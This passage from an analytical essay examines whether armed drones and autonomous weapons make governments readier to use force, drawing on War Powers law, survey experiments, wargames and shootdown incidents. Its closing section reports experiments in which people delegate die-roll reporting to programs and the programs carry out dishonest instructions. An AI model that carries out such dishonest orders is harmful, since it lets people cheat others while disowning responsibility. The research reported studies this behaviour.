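A remotely flown drone already keeps its crew out of danger, so an autonomous weapon would not make the "harm's way" argument much stronger. The official's statement applies equally whether a person or a machine picks the target. Autonomy might matter more to Koh's point about "introduction". The Resolution applies to armed forces, and a government lawyer could argue that a machine sent into a war zone is not a member of them. The obvious reply is that service members launch the machine and a commander decides where it goes.

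A harder case would be an autonomous patrol boat that returns fire. Anderson notes that past administrations have said that forces defending themselves against attack during a lawful mission are not being introduced into hostilities. Combined with the argument about danger to personnel, this position could let a president keep armed machines in a contested strait for months, exchanging fire with another navy, without starting the clock. The shooting might still count as hostilities under the 1975 definition, because it mentions exchanges of fire and not who might get hurt.

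Congress could close much of the gap by defining hostilities by the force Americans use as well as the danger they face. The Senate committee's 2011 text did this for a single operation. A 2023 amendment requires the president to report incidents in which American forces take part in an attack, "whether in an offensive or defensive capacity", but such a report does not start the 60-day clock. Just Security recommends writing a definition into the law and points to the National Security Powers Act, a bipartisan reform bill, as a model for wider changes. The 2021 Senate version of that bill would have counted as hostilities any use of lethal force by or against American forces, including force deployed remotely.

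The best argument against such a rule, found in Koh's testimony, is that a strict deadline can end a limited operation that is protecting civilians merely because Congress has failed to vote. Supporters can answer that Congress would be free to approve the operation, and that people under missile attack are in hostilities wherever the missile's operator sits. A new definition would still do little to improve enforcement. Trump accepted the word "hostilities" for Iran, but neither the deadline nor a resolution of both chambers stopped the war.

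## Would officers and citizens attack more readily with drones?

Survey experiments come closer to showing what the same people would have decided without drones, which strike records and legal opinions cannot show. A researcher describes the same crisis to everyone, randomly varies the force that would carry out the attack, and compares how many people in each group would go ahead.

### An attack on a chemical weapons plant

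*Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg 2019) reports the most direct test of this kind. Lin-Greenberg gave a scenario to 78 officers at two US Air Force colleges in October 2018 and to 303 American adults recruited online in January 2019. In the scenario, intelligence reports indicated that a hostile state had begun to develop chemical weapons, which it had threatened to use against its neighbours. The United States planned to destroy the production plant. One group read that special operations troops would carry out the attack, another that crewed bombers would, and a third that drones would.

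Everyone read that there was a 50 per cent chance that the enemy would attack the American force and a "moderate likelihood" of success. The officers imagined being planners at a regional command and said whether they would advise their director to launch the operation. The citizens said whether the United States should launch it.

| Force | Officers who would launch | 95% confidence interval | Citizens who would launch | 95% confidence interval |
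|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 2 of 25 (8%) | 1–28% | 62 of 102 (61%) | 51–70% |
| Crewed bombers | 8 of 26 (31%) | 15–52% | 50 of 96 (52%) | 42–62% |
| Drones | 17 of 27 (63%) | 43–80% | 60 of 105 (57%) | 47–67% |

Officers were twice as willing to launch drones as bombers, and almost eight times as willing to launch drones as ground troops. The groups were so small that the true gap between drones and bombers could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 58 percentage points. Among citizens, the type of force had no significant effect, and that sample was large enough that an effect as big as the officers' is unlikely.

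Officers and citizens gave almost the same answer about using drones. They differed most over ground troops, which 61 per cent of citizens but 8 per cent of officers would have sent. So the officers were much more careful with American lives, not more peaceful in general, and drones removed that reason for caution.

The officers' written explanations support this reading. Of the 25 who considered ground troops, 15 wrote that the mission was too risky or unlikely to succeed, compared with 10 of the 26 who considered bombers and 5 of the 27 who considered drones. Nine officers in the drone group mentioned the low risk to American forces, which nobody in the other two groups did. One called drones "expendable to achieve a national interest".

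Ten of the 27 officers still refused to send drones. Some doubted that a drone could destroy the plant, and others feared that a failed attack would provoke the enemy into using the chemical weapons. Some officers were willing to risk a bomber crew, one of them because the mission would protect innocent lives.

One major who rejected the bomber mission suggested delaying it or using a drone or a cruise missile instead. Officers who refuse to send a bomber may still favor attacking by other means, and the United States had cruise missiles, which put no crew at risk, long before it had armed drones. If real planners would have turned to those missiles, drones would add fewer attacks than the experiment's 32-point gap suggests.

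Varying the type of force may also have changed more than the danger to Americans. Soldiers on a raid can be taken prisoner, and the enemy may see a raid as a graver act of war than an air strike. In the model at the beginning, this means the officers may have expected a higher R as well as a higher L. Air Force officers may also have thought soldiers were the wrong choice for destroying a factory. The comparison between drones and bombers avoids most of these problems, so it is better evidence than the larger gap between drones and ground troops.

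In this scenario, Lin-Greenberg chose a banned class of weapon and a threatening enemy so that respondents would be less likely to question whether force was justified. His result therefore shows that officers became readier to attack when they had a strong reason, but not that drones would make them readier to attack when the reason was weak.

### When success is more or less likely

In a second experiment, 1,609 other American adults read about the same plant. This time Lin-Greenberg also varied whether the mission had a high or low likelihood of success. He asked people to rate the government's plan on a five-point scale from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve", rather than asking them whether to launch the attack.

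| Force | Approved when success was unlikely | Approved when success was likely |
|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 16% | 53% |
| Crewed aircraft | 20% | 61% |
| Drones | 40% | 77% |

Drones now clearly raised approval, by 16 to 20 points compared with crewed aircraft. Better odds of success raised it by about 40 points, whatever type of force was used. A crewed mission that would probably succeed was much more popular than a drone mission that would probably fail. This affects how to interpret the American strike record, because a government that chose drones for their accuracy or endurance could have gained more public support from the better odds of success than from having no crew on board.

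In the first experiment, the type of force made no difference to citizens. Lin-Greenberg offers several explanations. Nobody asks ordinary citizens whether to launch an attack, so they may not have thought the risks through. Many believed that the use of chemical weapons required a response, whatever the means, and some may not have wanted to look callous by doing nothing.

Chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the two experiments. In the second, drones beat ground troops by about 24 points. The counts from the first are compatible with anything from a 17-point advantage for ground troops to a 10-point advantage for drones, so 24 points is well outside that range. The change of question seems to have mattered. Someone who wants the plant destroyed may vote to launch whatever mission is on offer, yet still think that risking soldiers is a bad plan. Using a drone would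 make that person more likely to approve of the government's decision without changing whether they want an attack. A leader who worries about voters might still strike more readily because of that added approval.

The drone's advantage varied between groups. People who wanted the United States to play an active part in solving foreign conflicts supported attacks by ground troops and by drones about equally. If drones win over new supporters, those supporters are probably people who are more reluctant to intervene.

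### Which aircraft to send, or whether to attack

Lin-Greenberg also watched seven teams plan a mission in a wargame. Most of the players came from the American military. In the game, two invented states, Katunia and Dakastan, were in a dispute over a border region, and the United States had an air base in Dakastan. The teams had to photograph a suspected terrorist training camp just inside Katunia, whose president had threatened American aircraft that came near. They could use either an MC-12 Liberty, which carries a crew, or an unarmed Predator drone with similar sensors.

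Six teams sent only the Predator. A soldier with long special operations experience did not want "a Gary Powers incident", referring to the American spy-plane pilot whom the Soviet Union shot down and captured in 1960. An army officer joked, "who do you write a letter to if a drone is shot down?" Two teams also pointed out that a lost crew would need rescuing, which would endanger more people.

The seventh team was about to make the same choice until a special forces veteran argued that pilots notice things a camera misses. The team then decided to send both aircraft. In a real headquarters, too, one confident colleague might persuade the others to abandon their first instinct.

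A later round presented the same choice of aircraft for a show of force after a rival's missile test. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that neither round tested whether drones lead to more missions, because the teams chose which aircraft to send, not whether to send one. All seven might have sent the Liberty if no drone had been available.

For CNAS's *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016), the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald asked 2,148 Americans whether they would prefer an air strike by uncrewed aircraft, by crewed aircraft or by either, or no strike at all. If the enemy had strong air defences, 58 per cent wanted only uncrewed aircraft, compared with 23 per cent if the enemy could not threaten aircrews. The share who wanted no strike did not change significantly.

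Respondents turned against both kinds of strike when the objective had little value for national security, or when politicians or international opinion disagreed about whether the strikes were legal. Schneider and Macdonald conclude that drones do not lead the public to support strikes on low-value targets it would otherwise leave alone. This is some of the best evidence against the claim that drones make voters careless about the reasons for using force.

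The finding on danger to aircrews does not rule out that drones make people readier to attack. Drones were always among the options, so respondents could react to the danger by switching aircraft. Without drones, some of the 58 per cent might have preferred no strike. Critics of drones would predict that support for a strike holds steady as the danger grows. To settle the matter, the survey would have needed a group that could choose only between a crewed strike and none.

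CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, by Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Ben FitzGerald, describes a 2016 survey about a military proposal to send aircraft into disputed territory, with a 50 per cent chance that the enemy would shoot them down. Half the respondents read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. The respondents were 259 members of the American public, 263 members of the Indian public and 656 people whom CNAS had recruited as experts, nearly half of whom had served in the military.

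All three groups were significantly more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, the American public most of all. Almost 52 per cent of the Americans approved of sending drones. For crewed aircraft, this figure is reported to have "dropped by 10 percent", but that probably means it dropped to 10 per cent, because a 27-point gap on another question is described as "much smaller". Flying into disputed territory can easily start a fight, even though it is not itself an attack, and this evidence suggests that people accept that risk more readily when no crew is on board.

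### Why results for the public are mixed

Researchers disagree partly because they compare drones with different alternatives. In *Prone to Drone*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, Shelby found that people saw drones as less risky than ground forces and therefore supported military force more. The drone's advantage can disappear when the alternative is a crewed jet, as it did in Schneider and Macdonald's survey when aircrews faced little danger.

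In Europe, the safety of soldiers seems to have less influence. *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone et al., 2025) reports experiments in Italy, Poland and Germany. Telling participants that drones reduce the danger to soldiers did not significantly change support for drone strikes compared with traditional operations. Voters there may care less about this benefit, or they may already have known that a drone carries no pilot, in which case the information would not change their views.

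People also have other reasons to like drones. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) separates the pilot's safety from what it calls selectivity, the ability to hit a well-defined target with little harm to anyone nearby. Older weapons usually offered one at the expense of the other. A mortar is more selective than artillery, for example, but its crew has to be closer to the enemy. A drone can offer both, so someone who supports a drone strike may care about the pilot, civilians or hitting the target. Walsh and Schulzke ran survey experiments on Americans to study casualties, civilian harm and moral hazard, and concluded that drones had "important but nuanced effects" on support for force.

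Respondents may not picture the same weapon. In the survey by Schneider and Macdonald, 21 per cent thought that the F-16, a crewed fighter, was uncrewed. Sixty per cent believed that drones were both more precise than crewed aircraft and more likely to launch strikes, which Schneider and Macdonald say is wrong. Yet when civilians were near the target, more people wanted only crewed aircraft (25 per cent) than only drones (16 per cent). Changing "bomber" to "drone" in an experiment may therefore change respondents' beliefs about accuracy, the rules of engagement and civilian deaths, and not all of these changes favour the drone.

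The officers' results are more relevant to how governments decide, since officers write the plans that leaders choose from, though they do not order attacks. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg now argues that countries are increasing "the range of situations in which leaders are willing to deploy military force". None of his respondents was a head of government, and his experiment with officers supports an earlier step in that process, in which leaders receive more proposals for an attack.

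### Threats made with drones

A government that owns armed drones might also get what it wants by threatening to use them. Walsh and Schulzke draw on the theory that war is a failure of bargaining. Since fighting harms both sides, there is normally a range of settlements that both prefer to war, and the range is wider when war would do more harm.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses worth 20 by fighting. Each can then expect 50 − 20 = 30 from war, so both would rather accept any division that gives the first state between 30 and 70 than fight. If drones cut the first state's losses to 5, it can expect 45 from war, and the range shrinks to between 45 and 70. With fewer acceptable settlements, war becomes more likely. But drones may also increase the other state's losses. If those rise from 20 to 35, that state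 will accept as little as 15, and the range becomes 45 to 85, which is as wide as before but worse for the state without drones.

Whether that state gives way depends on whether it believes the threat. Many theorists think that a threat is more credible if it is expensive to make. Moving an army to a border shows resolve because a state that was bluffing would be unwilling to pay for it. By that logic, threatening to send cheap drones shows very little resolve. The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that this is wrong for long conflicts, because a state that can keep striking at almost no cost to itself can credibly threaten to do so.

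Between 2015 and 2017, Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers studying at the US National Defense University and Naval War College. The officers found costly signals less convincing than theorists had assumed. Stanford reports that her argument concerns the next generation of drones, which are more like fighter jets than the Predator, and applies mainly when only one side has them. When the study appeared, Zegart was a director of Kratos, which develops combat drones.

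Her survey covers how officers judge a threat, not how readily a government would carry it out. If drone threats work, a government may get its way without firing. But a government that finds threats easy to make may also make more of them, and then attack to avoid being caught bluffing. Drone threats could therefore raise or lower the threshold for using force.

### Approving a weapon and approving a war

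Most surveys about autonomous weapons ask whether people accept them. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports that these uses ranged from satellite image analysis to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

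The defence system was rated lowest in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the seven-point scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. People who believed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were clearly less willing to accept the system, but this belief only weakly predicted their view of military AI as a whole. The best predictor of that view was whether they thought AI was good for society.

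People who were more willing to use military force were also more supportive of military AI. People who already accept war may be more willing to accept its tools, so this does not show that the technology makes anyone more warlike. None of the six questions was about starting a war, and the one about the defence system was set on a battlefield.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023) describes an experiment with 999 Americans. In the scenario, a United Nations force in Nigeria had learned of a suspected insurgent training camp in a village, and a commander had already decided to attack. Participants chose between a drone whose human pilot picked the target and one whose software picked it. When they read nothing about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone.

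Telling some other participants that both drones carried the same risk doubled the odds that they would choose the autonomous one. When the risk was modestly higher for the piloted drone, the odds rose another tenfold. Starting from 7 per cent, these increases correspond to roughly 13 and then 60 per cent. A larger gap in risk made no significant further difference. When the risks were equal, a promise that officers would answer for unlawful deaths also made no significant difference.

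In a separate survey of 300 people, respondents guessed that the autonomous drone had a 55 per cent risk of misidentifying its target, compared with 37 per cent for the piloted one. Much of the resistance to autonomous weapons therefore seems to rest on a belief that they are less accurate, which a military could change by publishing good test results. That belief doesn't explain all of the resistance, since people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the human pilot.

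Accuracy seems to play a similar role outside the United States. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a February 2026 summary by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks affected opinion similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was highest in China.

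Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who has run her own surveys on autonomous weapons, objects to inferring too much from experiments like these. On the blog Duck of Minerva, she criticised an earlier experiment by Horowitz. When he gave respondents no added information, 48 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 38 per cent supported them. Opposition weakened when he asked people to assume that the weapons worked better or protected American troops. Carpenter points out that he never asked them to assume anything unfavourable, such as that the weapons malfunction or make war more likely.

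Part of her criticism also applies to *Algorithmic Aversion?*, because none of its groups read that the autonomous drone made more mistakes. But governments that want these weapons will also present favourable information, so the experiments may predict reasonably well how opinion would change if nobody contradicted those governments.

These answers don't show how readily people would go to war. Someone who thought the attack on the Nigerian village was wrong still had to choose a drone for it. Someone else might support the attack but hate the idea of software choosing the victims. If a government can carry out the same attack with a remotely piloted drone, public dislike of autonomous weapons affects its choice of weapon but not its threshold for using force. That dislike would prevent an attack only if an autonomous weapon were the only practical option, for example because the enemy was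 jamming the radio link that a pilot needs.

A newer experiment comes closer to testing the effect of delegation. In *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (2025), the political scientist Paul Lushenko notes that researchers had not tested the common claim that remote weapons win support by making their targets seem less human. He and his colleagues have surveyed Americans about drone strikes, varying how the target is described and whether an operator or a machine makes the decision, and are repeating the survey in Israel. To measure the threshold for using force, they would also need a group that considered the same strike by a crewed aircraft, and every respondent would need the option not to strike.

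## How states respond when a drone is shot down

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing any aircraft and did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Syrian rebels killed the pilot as he parachuted to the ground. This time Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, imposed sanctions on Turkey and sent a warship with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean.

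In June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump stressed that "we had nobody in the drone" and said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". He wrote on Twitter that he had called off air strikes after hearing that they might kill 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead (Lin-Greenberg, *Wargame of Drones*, 2022).

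Neither case proves that the response was milder because the drone had no crew. Turkey's second shootdown was harder to dismiss as an isolated accident than the first, and Russia was already bombing rebels in Syria. Trump nearly launched air strikes before calling them off, so the 2019 shootdown could easily have led to escalation over a drone.

### Calculation and anger

Lin-Greenberg uses the term "remote-controlled restraint" for his explanation of how states escalate after a loss. His experiments on the chemical weapons plant were about the decision to start using force. He expects a state to retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft, for two reasons.

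One explanation for a restrained response is that governments weigh the benefits of retaliating against the risk of escalation. A government retaliates partly to prevent the next attack, either by destroying the weapons that made the last one possible or by showing that it will punish attacks. It also worries about looking weak. But a response much larger than the original harm may provoke a still larger reply. A Predator costs just over $4 million and carries no crew, so its loss justifies little risk.

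People are also less angry when a drone is shot down than when someone is killed. Deaths make them want revenge, and angry people accept more risk to get it.

A lost drone is also easier to hide, because no family is waiting for news and no captured pilot can be shown on television. During the Cold War, the United States generally refused to acknowledge its lost drones, even after rivals displayed the wreckage in their capitals. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States mobilised forces on a large scale. President Nixon did not strike North Korea, however, so even a heavy loss of life does not always lead to retaliation.

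### The shootdown wargames

Lin-Greenberg tested the idea on the seven wargame teams that had chosen between a Predator and a crewed Liberty for the flight near Katunia. The 28 players acted as planners at an American air operations centre. In this round, Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance plane with a missile over Dakastan, an American ally, and wreckage fell on Katunia's side of the border. Four teams read that the plane was a Predator, and the other three read that it was a Liberty whose crew of four had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend what to do about the wreckage and whether to retaliate.

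None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike. They proposed diplomatic protests, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force. All three teams that lost a crew planned strikes, and two of them also wanted to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Suppose three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost. There are 35 possible sets of three teams that could lose a crew, and only one consists of exactly those three, so chance alone would produce this split about 3 per cent of the time.

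That figure assumes that teams were assigned to scenarios at random. But Lin-Greenberg explains in a footnote to his dissertation that he put four people who showed up without registering into their own team. Without that team, the odds would be one in 15 or one in 20, depending on which scenario it played.

The two groups also differed less than the count suggests. One drone team first agreed to destroy the missile site, then settled on a show of force. One of the teams that lost a crew planned no punitive strike and would have attacked only forces that interfered with recovering the bodies. Two of the three crewed teams chose punitive strikes, and none of the drone teams did. Even if the type of aircraft had no effect, randomly assigning the teams would produce that result one time in seven.

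The order of events in the game is a more serious problem. According to the schedule in the dissertation, all three teams that lost a crew had just dealt with a Katunian attack aircraft heading for an American base, while the four teams that lost a drone faced that aircraft only afterwards. The crewed teams may therefore have responded more harshly partly because Katunia had already provoked them.

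The players' discussions suggest that the deaths mattered. An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off," while an officer on a drone team said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But players on three of the four drone teams worried about looking weak, which Lin-Greenberg had not expected. They wanted to deter Katunia but thought a strike was too dangerous a response to the loss of a machine. Two of the teams that had lost a crew said they wanted to punish Katunia, but every team talked mostly about preventing future attacks. The games therefore support calculation more strongly than anger as an explanation for the teams' responses.

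### What if the pilot survives?

A survey can avoid the problem with the order of play by varying the aircraft at random. Lin-Greenberg asked 158 American officers how the United States should respond when a rival shoots down one of its aircraft. They could choose no action, a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a show of force or a limited air strike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses for a drone than for a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

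His dissertation gives a full breakdown for two other samples, the 78 officers and 1,609 members of the public who also considered the chemical weapons plant. The aircraft, either a crewed U-2 spy plane or a Global Hawk drone, was flying in international airspace. In the table, a "military response" means a show of force or an air strike.

| What the rival shot down | Officers for an air strike | Officers for any military response | Public for an air strike | Public for any military response |
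|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 12 of 21 (57%) | 17 of 21 (81%) | 106 of 396 (27%) | 186 of 396 (47%) |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 5 of 19 (26%) | 13 of 19 (68%) | 84 of 403 (21%) | 202 of 403 (50%) |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 6 of 19 (32%) | 10 of 19 (53%) | 64 of 404 (16%) | 144 of 404 (36%) |
| Drone | 4 of 19 (21%) | 7 of 19 (37%) | 33 of 406 (8%) | 80 of 406 (20%) |

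Among the officers, support for an air strike was much higher when the pilot died, but the other three groups are too small to compare reliably with one another. The public sample is large enough to show that having a pilot aboard matters even when nobody gets hurt. Twice as many people wanted an air strike when a pilot was shot down and rescued as when a drone was lost. Lin-Greenberg suggests that a rival who fires at a crewed aircraft has shown a willingness to kill, and that the pilot's survival may look like luck.

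This is better evidence for remote-controlled restraint than the wargames are, but it also shows the idea's limits. Four of the 19 officers who read about a drone would still have bombed the missile site.

### Shooting at drones more readily

If a government expects little retaliation for shooting down a drone, it has less reason to hold fire. Lin-Greenberg found this too when he asked officers and members of the public about an attack aircraft that approached a coalition base in the Middle East and did not answer the radio. When it was a drone, 20 of 39 officers were willing to shoot it down, compared with 4 of 39 when it had a pilot. Among 303 members of the public, the figures were 36 and 9 per cent.

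The wargame teams reacted similarly to the Katunian aircraft heading for their base. Players who faced a crewed jet wondered whether the pilot was lost, defecting or unable to use the radio. Those who faced a drone were quicker to assume it was hostile, and some skipped the warnings that might have turned it back. They also had a practical reason, since warning shots are of little use if there is no pilot to see them.

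Defenders' greater readiness to shoot down drones could cancel out the restraint that states show after losing one. If the officers' answers are rough probabilities, defenders shoot down 51 per cent of intruding drones and 21 per cent of those losses provoke an air strike, so about 11 in 100 intrusions end in an air strike. For crewed aircraft, the figures are 10 per cent and, if the pilot dies, 57 per cent, which gives about 6 in 100. The public's answers give about 3 in 100 for drones and 2.5 in 100 for crewed aircraft.

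These sums cannot show that drones lead to more air strikes, because they combine answers about different incidents and the officer groups were small. Shooting down a crewed aircraft is also worse in itself, because it may kill the pilot. But the sums show that milder retaliation for each lost drone doesn't necessarily mean less retaliation overall.

Drones may also increase the number of intrusions. China, for example, flies drones near disputed islands in the East China Sea to challenge Japan's claims (Lin-Greenberg 2019, *Game of Drones*).

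Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a harsher response, particularly from a state with few drones to spare, though none of his experiments tested a second loss. One of his drone teams threatened armed retaliation if Katunia fired again, which would have made it harder for the United States to overlook the loss of a second Predator.

### When the drone makes the attack

Remote-controlled restraint applies to the side that loses a drone. People attacked by a drone have no such reason to hold back, because the attack can kill as many of them as an attack by a crewed aircraft.

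Five days after an American drone killed Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. The missiles killed nobody, though more than 100 Americans suffered brain injuries, and neither government escalated further. Iran retaliated because the United States had killed one of its most powerful generals, and it is hard to see why the aircraft's lack of a pilot would have mattered. The two governments may have held back more because no Americans had died than because the United States had used a drone.

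An unarmed drone can also lead to an attack. Woodhams and Borrie, in *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis*, describe how Israel brought down an Iranian drone that entered its airspace in February 2018, then bombed the Iranian positions in Syria from which it thought the drone had come. During the raid Israel lost an F-16, apparently to a Syrian missile. Israel had lost nothing when the drone came down, so a theory about how owners respond to losing drones could not have predicted the raid.

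Woodhams and Borrie also warn about misunderstandings. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a drone is armed and may assume that it is, and governments seldom explain the rules under which they fly drones. In December 2017 an Indian drone crossed the disputed border with China after a technical failure. China accused India of invading its airspace, but the two countries settled the matter through diplomacy.

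### India and Pakistan in May 2025

In May 2025 India and Pakistan became the first nuclear-armed states to use large numbers of drones against each other. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India struck targets in Pakistan with missiles on 7 May, and Pakistan shot down Indian jets that night. Over the next two days each side sent drones against the other. India said Pakistan had launched 300 to 400 in one night, and Pakistan said it had brought down dozens of Indian drones. On 10 May they attacked each other's air bases and then agreed to a ceasefire.

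Neither government seems to have treated a lost drone as a reason to retaliate, which fits Lin-Greenberg's idea. But many of these drones carried explosives and were built to destroy themselves on impact, so their owners expected to lose them, as they would a missile. Restraint after losing such a weapon is much weaker evidence for that idea than restraint after losing a reusable aircraft like the one Iran shot down in 2019.

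Attacks by drones did bring retaliation. On 8 May India bombed Pakistani air defence radars, citing Pakistan's drone and missile attacks. The drone exchanges may have let both governments respond without sending pilots, or they may have been a step towards the attacks on air bases; the order of events fits either account.

A more useful comparison for the lost jets is February 2019, when Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot. According to Lin-Greenberg, India's national security adviser reportedly threatened missile strikes before Pakistan released the pilot. In 2025 India lost more than one jet, but it said all its pilots were home and Pakistan held no prisoner. No similar ultimatum followed. This suggests that the fate of the crew can matter more than the value of the aircraft, although India may have attacked the air bases partly in response to the lost jets.

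### Drones over NATO countries

In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland, and NATO jets shot some of them down. Nine days later three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace, and NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not fire. MIT News presents this contrast as part of a wider pattern in how states treat drones and crewed aircraft. Russia did not retaliate for the drones, so the events seem to fit both halves of Lin-Greenberg's argument, that states are more willing to shoot down drones than crewed aircraft and less likely to retaliate when they lose them. But the drones were also more threatening than the jets, because they flew deep into Poland and could have hit houses, while the jets stayed over the Gulf of Finland for about 12 minutes.

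The incidents of November 2026 show how routine such encounters have become. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones strayed over the Baltic states in one night, while Ukraine was attacking north-western Russia. NATO jets tried twice to shoot one down over Lithuania and failed (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026). Ukrainian drones had strayed into the region several times that year, so this one may well have been Ukrainian too. It is hard to imagine the jets trying to shoot down a friendly country's aircraft with a pilot aboard.

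Identifying a drone's owner can be hard. When a drone briefly entered Latvia on 27 November, the military sent an interceptor drone after it but did not say where the intruder had come from (Cole, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, 2026). A state that cannot identify the owner has nobody to retaliate against, so it may hold back for reasons unrelated to the drone having no crew.

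Commanders do not always fire at drones, either. A few days earlier, a Russian drone had entered Poland. *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the military authorised a shootdown but held fire when the drone turned east. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Drone Enters NATO Airspace* adds that commanders had considered the safety of civilians. After three Russian missiles also crossed into Poland that month, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that members still disagreed about shooting down drones and missiles over Ukraine, according to B.T.'s *Nato-lande er uenige om nedskydning af droner over Ukraine* (2026). Such a shootdown would kill no Russian pilot, but some governments evidently think that Russia would care about NATO's more direct involvement in the war even if it did not care about the drone.

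### More frequent force that seldom escalates

Lin-Greenberg (2025) concludes in *The Remote Revolution* that drones lead states to use force more often during crises, but that the resulting confrontations seldom escalate. He argues that this is because states show restraint after losing a drone, drones gather intelligence that can prevent a larger conflict, and drone attacks offend a target state's honour less than crewed attacks do. Iran's violent response to the drone strike that killed Soleimani is hard to reconcile with the last point, unless Iran would have responded even more violently to a crewed attack.

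He told MIT News that the 1960 summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev would very likely have gone ahead if Gary Powers's spy plane had been a drone. He describes the trends as "probabilistic rather than deterministic" and does not claim that drones prevent war. He also warns that leaders who see drones as cheap may start more confrontations, which he calls a moral hazard. Most of the aircraft he studied had remote pilots, and he regards the effect of greater autonomy as an open question.

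His conclusion is reassuring only if drones reduce the chance that a confrontation becomes a war by a larger factor than they increase the number of confrontations. If they halve that chance but triple the number of confrontations, there will be one and a half times as many wars. Nobody has measured the number of confrontations and the risk per confrontation together.

The two quantities also affect each other. In the model introduced at the beginning, the effective drone had a total cost of 25, of which 15 was the expected cost of retaliation, and the leader's threshold was 50. If the leader now expects that losing a drone will not start a cycle of reprisals, and this lowers the expected cost of retaliation to 5, the total cost falls to 15 and the threshold to 30. The leader is then more willing to start a confrontation because they expect it to stay small.

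Even if wars become rarer, the people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed. Lin-Greenberg counts escalation as controlled when a crisis stays at the level of skirmishes or covert action. People still die in skirmishes, though the definition is sensible for someone who wants to prevent a major war. Each confrontation also brings a risk of mistakes. On the night Iran fired missiles in reply to Soleimani's killing, its air defence forces mistook a Ukrainian airliner for an American missile and killed all 176 people on board. During the drone alerts of November 2026, one warning to seek shelter covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people in Lithuania, which was not at war.

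Voters in the country that sends the drones may notice little of this. In an essay that draws on Lin-Greenberg's book, Schleusener argues that distance will erode democratic accountability unless governments reform their institutions. Losing a crew can force a government to account for its actions. After Powers was shot down, the American government first claimed that he had been flying a weather plane. Once Khrushchev produced the pilot alive, Eisenhower had to admit to the spying, and he stopped the flights over the Soviet Union. If the aircraft had been a drone, Eisenhower might have kept denying the spying and sent another drone.

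## Experiments on delegating dishonesty to machines

In almost all the evidence so far, people decided on the harm themselves, however far away they were. Psychologists have also studied what happens when people let a machine decide, but mostly with cheating instead of violence. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) call machines "moral proxies" when people use them to carry out or disguise questionable acts. *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, by Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, distinguishes such delegates from advisers, which leave the choice to the person.

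Delegation could increase wrongdoing in two ways. First, the person who gives an order may feel less responsible for the result, particularly if they can get what they want without spelling it out, which is one route to moral disengagement. They would then give more bad orders. Second, a human being may refuse to carry out a bad order, whereas a machine has no conscience and nothing to lose. If machines simply obey, more bad orders will take effect even if people give no more of them than before.

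### Dice, rules and dials

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas in 13 experiments, published in Nature as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They began with a standard measure of cheating. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results. For each roll, they earned the reported number in US cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

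The first study randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had a simple program report for them.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | About 95% |
| Program with explicit rules | Stated what to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| Program with training data | Chose example reports that were honest, partly dishonest or always six | About 50% |
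| Program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The second study had 801 participants, and those in the three machine groups could choose whether to delegate or report for themselves. About half delegated with each kind of program, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more to do so when the instructions could be vague. The results for those who delegated were almost the same as in the first study. People do not seem to have chosen to delegate because vague instructions offered cover for dishonesty, but those who delegated did use that cover when it was available.

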